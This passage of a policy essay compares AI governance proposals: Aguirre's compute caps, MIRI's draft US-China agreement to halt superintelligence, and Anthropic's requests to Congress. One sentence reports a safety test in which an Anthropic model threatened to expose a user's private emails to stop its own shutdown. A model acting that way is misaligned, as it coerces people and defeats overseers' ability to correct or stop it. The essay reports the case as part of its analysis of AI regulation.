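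| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the developer's national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with approval from each country where people can use the model |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | The national authority's approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus measures such as a permanent kill switch |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

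Under Aguirre's definitions, GPT-4 belongs in RT-1 because it is strong only in generality. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games without being told the rules, belongs in RT-2 because it is strong in generality and intelligence. A system counts as autonomous if someone could "easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision, so a developer couldn't keep an expert-level general model in RT-2 just by selling it without the software that turns it into an agent.

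The tiers catch systems that a compute threshold would miss, but they require harder judgements. A regulator can add up operations, whereas experts will disagree about when a model is strong in generality, and a company with a billion-dollar product will have lawyers to dispute its classification.

### Objections to compute caps

The most serious difficulty with any compute cap is that algorithms improve. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^28 FLOP today would fit under his cap in about two and a half years. He admits that if the most capable models followed the same trend, a cap "would not be a useful one for very long".

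There is also evidence that, at any one time, computation is only a loose guide to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some people suspect xAI lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more overall once experiments are included. Aguirre's rules would not count many of those experiments.

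His main reply, on the podcast, is that human-level ability probably requires a minimum amount of computation. He doubts that anyone will match GPT-4 with a thousandth of its computation, and he notes that training GPT-4 took very roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. If so, a cap near current levels should allow somewhat better systems but prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

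I don't think this helps the 10^27 figure much.

The cap is nearly 50 times GPT-4's training total, which Construction Physics puts at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If a brain's worth of computation is enough for human-level ability, developers could go well beyond that level while staying under the cap, so the argument supports a much lower limit. Aguirre partly accepts this, since he says a cap is unlikely to prevent AGI unless it is "quite low" and relies on liability and the risk tiers to do so instead.

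He would also let the international agency lower the cap as algorithms improve, and he accepts that regulators might eventually have to judge systems by their abilities instead. A cap may itself slow some of that improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Developers under a cap could still make other gains, but they would miss any that appear only above it.

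Another objection is that a cap on training alone can miss models like o1, which do more of their computation after training. Aguirre replies that running a model this way also takes a lot of computation, which governments can limit too, and this is why he proposes the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. This is a good answer for now, but as chips get faster, the same limit will apply to ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips, which would give regulators far more owners to watch. Aguirre expects complaints about privacy and acknowledges that the scheme resembles nationalising computation, but he prefers that to governments taking over the most powerful AI itself.

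### Each measure without the federal government

Some compute oversight could continue if the federal government refused to take part. International standards bodies could write the rules for counting compute without the US standards agency, and other governments could require compute totals from companies that want to sell to their citizens. Some laws already use compute thresholds. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, gives 10^25 FLOP for the European Union and 10^26 for California and New York. But without the federal register, there would be no national record of models that American companies train and use only internally.

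Without US federal regulation, the caps mostly fail. Aguirre assigns them to the "jurisdictions hosting AI systems", so another country's cap would not apply to American data centres. In principle, Taiwan could require TSMC to build the controls into every chip, and the Netherlands could put similar conditions on ASML, the only company that makes the machines for etching advanced chips. Either government would have to confront both the US government and its own country's most valuable company, and the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Nvidia could enforce the caps voluntarily, but it would have to limit its best customers.

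Liability depends less on the federal government than the other measures do. State courts and legislatures make most American law on compensation for injuries, and Aguirre notes that AI developers are already liable for damage they cause. A state could declare AGI development abnormally dangerous, accredit auditors to judge who qualifies for the safe harbours and let its courts halt a project, unless Congress overrode it. The size exemption needs only the developer's own credible estimates, so it could work without a federal register. The rules would still vary between states without federal action, and lawsuits would remain a weak defence against a catastrophe.

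Under the risk tiers, national authorities "wherever the model can be used" approve its release, so Britain or France could refuse an American RT-3 system. But permission to train comes from the authority with jurisdiction over the developer, which for most frontier developers means a US agency. Without such an agency, American training runs go unlicensed, as they would under ControlAI's plan. Aguirre makes much the same criticism of the EU's AI Act, which he says can keep dangerous systems off the European market but can't prevent their development.

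The international steps in Appendix B also depend on the United States pausing first. It is then supposed to use the possibility of resuming to get other countries to negotiate. If it never pauses, it lacks that leverage, and China has little reason to accept limits that American companies don't face. Aguirre's website calls his measures "politically feasible", but he begins his account of them by supposing that the desire to stop is already widespread. He thinks that will take either an intense campaign of public education or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster".

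## MIRI's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Aguirre's plan starts with an American pause and leaves a deal with China until later, but MIRI would seek the deal first because it expects little from a pause by one country. In September 2025 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Two months later MIRI's technical governance team described what governments could do to prevent this.

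Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from becoming more capable. People could keep using existing models such as ChatGPT. The halt might last for decades. One possible condition for ending it is several years of success in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else could continue, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

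The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

### From the book's treaty to a deal between two powers

MIRI had already put a draft treaty on the book's website. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* explains that members of the House and Senate, among others, had asked which legislative proposals would help. The treaty itself, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits on computation as the November agreement but a different way of making decisions. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security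 Council and ten for elected countries. The council would decide most matters by majority vote.

In the November draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when they agree. Either can veto a decision of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Scher and colleagues think no agreement would be viable without both countries, since they lead the field. This structure probably reflects more realistically who would hold power, but it also makes the agreement depend more on Washington.

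### What developers could still train

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Operating a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

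These limits are far stricter than those in the other plans. MIRI's ban on training would start at a tenth of the compute at which ControlAI would require a licence, and at a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times MIRI's limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are freely available online, so Scher and colleagues don't try to withdraw them. They set the lower limit on post-training to stop people from making these models much more capable.

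Like ControlAI, Scher and colleagues use computation as a stand-in for ability, and they chose a low limit to leave room for error and for better algorithms. They also note that arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

A developer training a model between the two thresholds would have to provide its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the total computation. It could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and give written approval, so a French university could need American and Chinese permission to train a mid-sized language model. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above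 the upper threshold, where training would otherwise be banned.

### Sixteen chips

The limit on clusters is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university lab might own that many. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their maximum, the cluster performs 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, the cluster would take about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Matching the total compute used to train GPT-4 would take almost a century.

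Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheat, with faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilisation. They estimate that someone with a small undeclared cluster would need about a week to train a model that should have been monitored, and two years to train a prohibited one.

A cheater could also link several small clusters. Ten working together without any loss of speed would do five years of work in six months. The draft counts chips networked for a joint task as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to find the linked clusters.

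### Finding and watching the chips

Countries would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

The largest sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. One H100 uses about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with 100,000 of them uses as much as a city. Scher and colleagues expect every cluster above 10,000 chips to be monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. But they allow about two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline.

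New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the agreement, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories produced all the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Taiwan's status complicates this, since most production is there and China would object to treating Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

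Inspectors would also have to check what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does. Slow network connections between groups of chips could therefore make a large training run impractical while still allowing people to use ChatGPT. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher described the research on these methods as early-stage. Chips with secure built-in reporting might take another two to five years to develop.

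A country that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. That approval would have to be unanimous, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, whereas the book's treaty required only a majority. The November draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and relying on their intelligence agencies to check it independently.

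Employees may be the best source of information about a secret project. The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and require member states to offer them asylum. An engineer who knew of a hidden data centre in China or Nevada could report it anonymously and then move abroad.

### Limits on research

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would Aguirre's cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in under three years a developer could match GPT-4 with less than 10^24 FLOP. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work of 16, and governments would have to start monitoring home computers.

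The November draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training across scattered sites and the design of better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would be exempt. The book's treaty went further and covered any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

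To enforce this, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. In his talk, Scher suggested placing auditors at OpenAI to check that it had given up frontier training. Under the November draft, the United States and China would supply the auditors, so some of those at OpenAI could be Chinese officials.

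### States that stay outside

A country that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, which would give governments a reason to sign. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, which the draft calls "Protective Actions".

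The draft limits the use of force. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and members would have to explain publicly what they were targeting and under what conditions they would stop. Members could not use force to take territory or overthrow a government, and they would agree not to retaliate against a legitimate attack. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. In that case, two nuclear-armed countries attacked one without nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

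A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. If the United States signed and a later president wanted to withdraw, the country would have to give up most of its AI industry to do so. The Senate seems very unlikely to accept this clause as written.

### What Washington would have to do

The agreement needs a president willing to propose to China that both countries halt development. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, that the restrictions would hurt industry and financial markets, and that inspections could expose secrets. American negotiators would also have to accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, in exchange for similar access in China.

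Congress would then have to pass a law binding American companies to the agreement. It passed such a law in 1998, after the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. An AI law would have to ban large training runs, require owners to declare their chips and create penalties for forbidden research. If the government took any chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for them. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion.

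The research ban would face the hardest legal test. Scher said in his talk that a general ban on research would violate the First Amendment by default. The nearest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government could start with a milder measure, such as a pause in federal funding like the one it imposed in 2014 on research that makes viruses more dangerous, but private AI companies don't depend on federal grants.

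Under MIRI's draft, Washington would have to do more than restrain American companies. It would also have to use its influence over the chip supply. Nvidia would need to hand over sales records and accept tracking of everything it sold, and American export controls would have to keep chips away from countries outside the agreement. To enforce the halt against others, the United States would need to use intelligence resources to find secret projects and be prepared to use sanctions or force.

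### Political will and preparing for a change

MIRI doesn't claim that such an agreement is likely soon. Scher and colleagues write that the political will "does not exist today" and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They said the same in a conference version published in July 2026. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, but this claim is hard to disprove because it is conditional.

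MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, replies that a lack of support is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't." A crisis, a near miss, public pressure or a better understanding among policymakers could change minds, and MIRI wants a text ready for that moment. MIRI has also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures since 2017, in a collection last updated in October 2026. MIRI compiled them to show that China is willing to discuss AI governance, though accepting American inspectors would be a much larger step.

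The draft includes a possible series of steps toward the agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as attacks on power grids, and start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure communication channels and warn each other about major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. Scher and colleagues present this as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In the notes to the book's treaty, however, MIRI advises against taking smaller steps first because it thinks the situation is already out of hand.

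MIRI had considered other government strategies before it wrote either text. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda published that May, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, a "US National Project", the federal government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. MIRI prefers an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI internationally, followed at some point by a coordinated halt.

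A government could build the ability to halt AI development without deciding to halt it. An official who doubts that superintelligence is near could still support a register of AI chips as insurance. But Barnett and Scher look to the US national security community for much of this work, so the preparation also depends on the US government. Researchers outside government can do some of it, for example by using satellite images to look for data centres.

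### Cheating and the temptation to race

Scher doubts verification more than any other part of the scheme. He told his audience that it was unclear whether governments could find small data centres, and he called verifying compliance with a research ban "a pretty tough part". He also worried that both governments might hide some chips and a few top scientists before inspectors arrived. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If one per cent of the lower figure were at a hidden site, those 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month at 40% utilisation.

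MIRI's answer is to combine many imperfect detection methods. A secret project might evade satellites but still leave sales records, use a lot of electricity or employ someone who reveals it. This is reasonable for a large project, because it involves many people and a lot of equipment. As Scher and colleagues admit, it is weaker for a handful of researchers looking for a better algorithm on ordinary computers.

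Algorithms may also be improving much faster than the draft assumes. In December 2025 MIRI's governance team published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an earlier model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, a developer could match GPT-4 within the draft's limit in about nine months. The finding strengthens the case for restricting research, but it also means a small failure of those restrictions would matter more. A much lower limit on training may not solve the problem. When MIRI explained its thresholds on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. The reader thought planners should avoid relying on a limit that low, because it would be practically impossible to enforce.

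Delay makes verification harder in another way. Inspectors can keep track of a few thousand human researchers, but if AI systems do the research, inspectors must monitor how existing models are used as well as who is training new ones. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that models weren't yet capable enough for this to be a serious problem. They designed their scheme for that situation and warn that monitoring could become much more expensive or even impossible if that changes.

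Even with good inspections, a government might break the agreement because it wanted superintelligence for itself. Scher replies that a superintelligence built without solving alignment, unlike a nuclear weapon, would destroy the country that built it along with its enemies. If both governments believe this, neither would expect to gain by cheating. Abecassis, another of the draft's co-authors, compares the agreement to a military coalition of former rivals against a common threat.

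The United States and China may not both share MIRI's belief that building superintelligence would be suicidal, or may not share it for long. A president who thinks American engineers have solved alignment would instead expect a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues include the threat of force partly to deter leaders who misjudge the danger in this way. They also concede that a government might one day abandon the agreement and build superintelligence because it feared that someone else was doing so in secret. As an extra safeguard, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. This would make cheating riskier, but it would also give each country a way to cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute.

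### Without the United States

The November draft would not work if other countries signed it and waited for the United States to join. Half of its governing council would be missing, nobody could give the required American approval for a monitored training run, and China would have to pay the whole regular budget until the council gained another member. The book's treaty would work better in principle, because its council could make decisions with the American seat empty. A group of middle powers could adopt the book's treaty or rewrite the November draft.

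Neither version would halt progress towards superintelligence. If an American pause would delay it by six months because China is close behind, a pause by everyone except the United States would not delay the leading developers at all. It might reduce the pressure on them to hurry, but they would still be competing with one another. As under Aguirre's plan, China would have little reason to stop.

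The measures against outsiders would fail as well. They are designed for the United States and China to jointly press smaller countries to comply, but here the main outsider would be the United States. Members could refuse to sell it chips or equipment, but American companies would keep what they already had. Sanctions would be hard to sustain against such a large economy, and bombing a data centre in Texas would risk nuclear war.

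Governments could still do some of the supporting work. They could register the chips on their own territory, test inspection methods on each other's data centres and offer asylum to American whistleblowers. If a later US administration changed its mind, trained inspectors and a tested system would already be in place, which could save months. In the meantime, American companies could keep training models above the limit and improving their algorithms, so chips might no longer be the main thing inspectors needed to track.

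## Anthropic's requests to Congress and the White House

Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the companies that MIRI's agreement would stop. It wants to keep developing more capable AI, but under rules that also bind its competitors. It usually writes about "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence. Powerful AI means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In its submission on the White House AI Action Plan (2025), Anthropic expected such systems as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

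Most of Anthropic's requests to the federal government appear in that submission and three other Anthropic documents: *The case for targeted regulation* (October 2024), *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) and *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). The requests became weaker in 2025 and much stronger in 2026.

| Request | What developers would have to do | Who would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
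| October 2024 | Publish a safety policy and the results of risk tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| March 2025 | Nothing at first; test for national security risks if evidence of critical ones appeared | Federal testers, by agreement with companies | None |
| July 2025 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of tests | The developer itself | Lying about compliance would be illegal; no amount given |
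| June 2026 | Test for four catastrophic risks, publish reports, hire an outside evaluator and secure its models | The evaluator and a government agency | Fines that rise with global revenue, and possibly a ban on releasing models |

### A company policy as a model for law

Anthropic based its October 2024 request on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary, conditional promises it adopted in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. The company called such policies a prototype for regulation rather than a substitute, because neither lawmakers nor the public could check whether a developer was keeping its promises.

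Anthropic wanted governments to act within 18 months, by April 2026, because AI was progressing so quickly. In October 2023 its Claude 2 model could solve about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, and a year later Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve 49%. The company had warned in 2023 that models might pose real risks in hacking and weapons development within two or three years, and it now thought those risks were substantially closer.

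The law Anthropic requested would make developers publish their safety policies and the results of risk tests on each new generation of models. It would also push them to adopt effective policies, because otherwise "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". A regulator might set the standard a policy had to meet, or name the dangers and leave the details to the company. Anthropic didn't choose between these methods or specify who would verify a company's statements and what would happen if they were false.

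This vagueness may partly reflect Anthropic's experience with SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a month earlier. In a letter to Newsom that August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had mixed feelings because a law written before the risks are clear may create pointless work and miss the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own policy, but a company can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

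Anthropic preferred a federal law. It would apply across the country, draw on the government's knowledge of subjects such as bioterrorism, and strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. But the company doubted that Congress would act in time, so it supported state laws as a backstop and accepted that a federal law could later override them.

### Smaller requests in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its testing agreements. It also asked for NIST to work with the intelligence agencies and other departments on tests for national security risks, and for the testers to get access to classified computers. Anthropic thought developers should have to run such tests if there was evidence that AI posed critical risks, but it thought the government first needed the capacity to gather that evidence.

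This order of events makes sense for a new testing body, but it is somewhat circular. Much of the evidence that a model is dangerous comes from testing it, and a developer could decline to take part until the tests became mandatory. Anthropic's example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released free online. Anthropic didn't consider R1 a direct threat to national security, but found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner was clearly malicious. Federal testers could examine R1 without DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download it, but they could not examine an American company's unreleased model without that company's permission.

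In much of the submission, Anthropic asked the government to help American AI companies grow. The company wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, tighter controls on chip exports to China, and AI tools for federal employees who handle text, images, audio or video.

In June Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, although it had no federal rules ready to replace what the states would have provided. Amodei opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* essay, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025). He described a test in which an Anthropic model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down, and compared such tests to wind-tunnel trials for aircraft.

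Anthropic's July proposal would require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing risks from weapons of mass destruction and from models acting against their makers' intentions. They would also have to publish a "system card" summarising the tests on each model they released. Anthropic's example thresholds for these developers were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each company would certify its own compliance. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who reported the lie.

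The July proposal was clearer than the October one about false statements but weaker overall. Anthropic no longer asked for a law that would push companies towards effective policies. It thought rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods go out of date within months. A developer could therefore comply with the law by promising very little and doing only that, which was the problem Anthropic had identified nine months earlier.

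The White House published its AI Action Plan later that month. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed the plan's support for safety testing but still wanted transparency standards and strict export controls. Without a federal law, it endorsed California's transparency bill, SB 53, on 8 September. It still preferred federal rules but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

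In December, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic repeated its request for a federal version of the law. It argued that a legal duty would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition increased. Anthropic publicly dropped one of its own commitments two months later.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

The original Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic had counted on governments to help it keep that promise. It expected that a single company probably couldn't provide some of the safeguards for its most advanced models, such as protection against hostile states. It hoped that by the time it needed those safeguards, the dangers would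 be obvious and governments would be coordinating a response.

Version 3.0 replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still promises to delay development in two situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
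- If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

It makes no such promise in a close race with a careless competitor, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but that leaves the decision to the company.

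The lack of federal rules was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for version 3.0. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) listed three problems: uncertainty about the risks, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that no company could easily provide alone. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models were out before they finished. On security, Anthropic cited a RAND report for the view that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from the national security agencies.

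Company leaders put more emphasis on competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, Futurism reported. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. These reasons are connected, because binding rules would have stopped competitors from gaining by ignoring the risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

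Still, Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment before keeping it would have meant falling behind other developers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. If so, the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. Anthropic could release itself from the commitment because it was voluntary. If Congress had written it into law, Anthropic would have needed Congress to change it.

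### The power to block a release

The 18 months Anthropic had given governments ran out in April 2026 without a federal law. In June it asked for much more than transparency. Amodei now wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. He explained that disclosure rules had "felt like all that was possible" in earlier years, but that Claude Mythos Preview had shown the risks were real. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

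The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Each developer would publish a safety framework, certify every year that it was following the framework, and issue a risk report at least every six months. It would have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model, to a government agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it agreed with the developer's main conclusions.

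The agency could seek fines for skipped tests or missing reports, with larger fines for repeated violations. Anthropic is less definite about how the government should block dangerous models, and offers several options. In the one it describes most fully, the agency could act if a developer hadn't completed its reports or evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek to stop the developer from releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict a model already in use.

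Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model could help a small group make a dangerous virus despite its safeguards. Under the most cautious version of Anthropic's proposal, the agency would have to take the developer to court, although it could get a temporary order if the danger was imminent. If neither the evaluator nor the developer found a significant risk, the agency couldn't act just because its own scientists disagreed.

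Much therefore depends on the evaluator, which the developer would normally choose. Anthropic recognises that companies might look for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to high-stakes cases. The limits on the agency are partly meant to prevent political favouritism. This was a practical concern, since the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models the same month through export controls, which require no independent evaluation.

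The comparison with the FAA makes the proposal sound stricter than it is. The FAA approves an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but Anthropic's framework doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a model's release. The evaluator mainly reviews a risk report that may come out only twice a year, so people could use a new model for months before the review appeared.

None of the listed remedies would let the government stop a training run either, although ControlAI, Aguirre and MIRI all want governments to have that power. Amodei accepts that tougher measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if the most powerful AI turns out to be more like nuclear material than aircraft. In September he called for coordination on the speed of AI progress in another essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

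Anthropic also set stricter conditions for overriding state laws. It said Congress should do so only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework, and only for the specific functions that law covered. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill circulating in June, would not have met the first condition. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo a form of outside audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That is more than Anthropic requested in 2025, but the company noted that its proposal for a power to block models went beyond the existing proposals in Congress.

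OpenAI published its own request, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June. It calls for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, which is stricter on timing than Anthropic's framework. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire outside auditors every year, and the federal framework would override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Anthropic's proposal has a similar weakness, and the company acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists.

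### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He said it was frightening people about AI to achieve this, and harming startups. Developments Today's *Anthropic is shifting from transparency to enforcement* notes that the 2026 proposals won't end the debate about whether AI companies seek rules that favour established firms. The suspicion is reasonable in general, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can.

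Anthropic responds that it would exempt small developers. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $900 million would escape the 2026 rules, even if it trained a model far above 10^25 FLOP. The rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, with fines that depend on revenue. This is a good answer for startups, but it weakens the safety case, because having few customers doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make sense, but only as a response to the falling cost of training dangerous models.

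A company can also gain an advantage when the law requires what it already does. Anthropic compared the safety framework in its July 2025 proposal to its Responsible Scaling Policy, so complying would have required little extra from it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state rules that mirror industry practice became law while the most demanding proposals failed. This could reflect the industry's influence, but legislators may also prefer rules that companies have shown they can follow.

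The 2026 request is harder to explain as self-interest, since it would let the government block Anthropic's own products. It might still hurt some competitors more, because a developer that publishes its model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, could hardly obey an order to restrict a released model. In 2024 Anthropic argued that regulation should not favour or disfavour such developers unless tests showed that their models were more or less dangerous. Anthropic's clearest commercial gain would probably come from tighter export controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors rather than American startups.

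### What states and companies could supply instead

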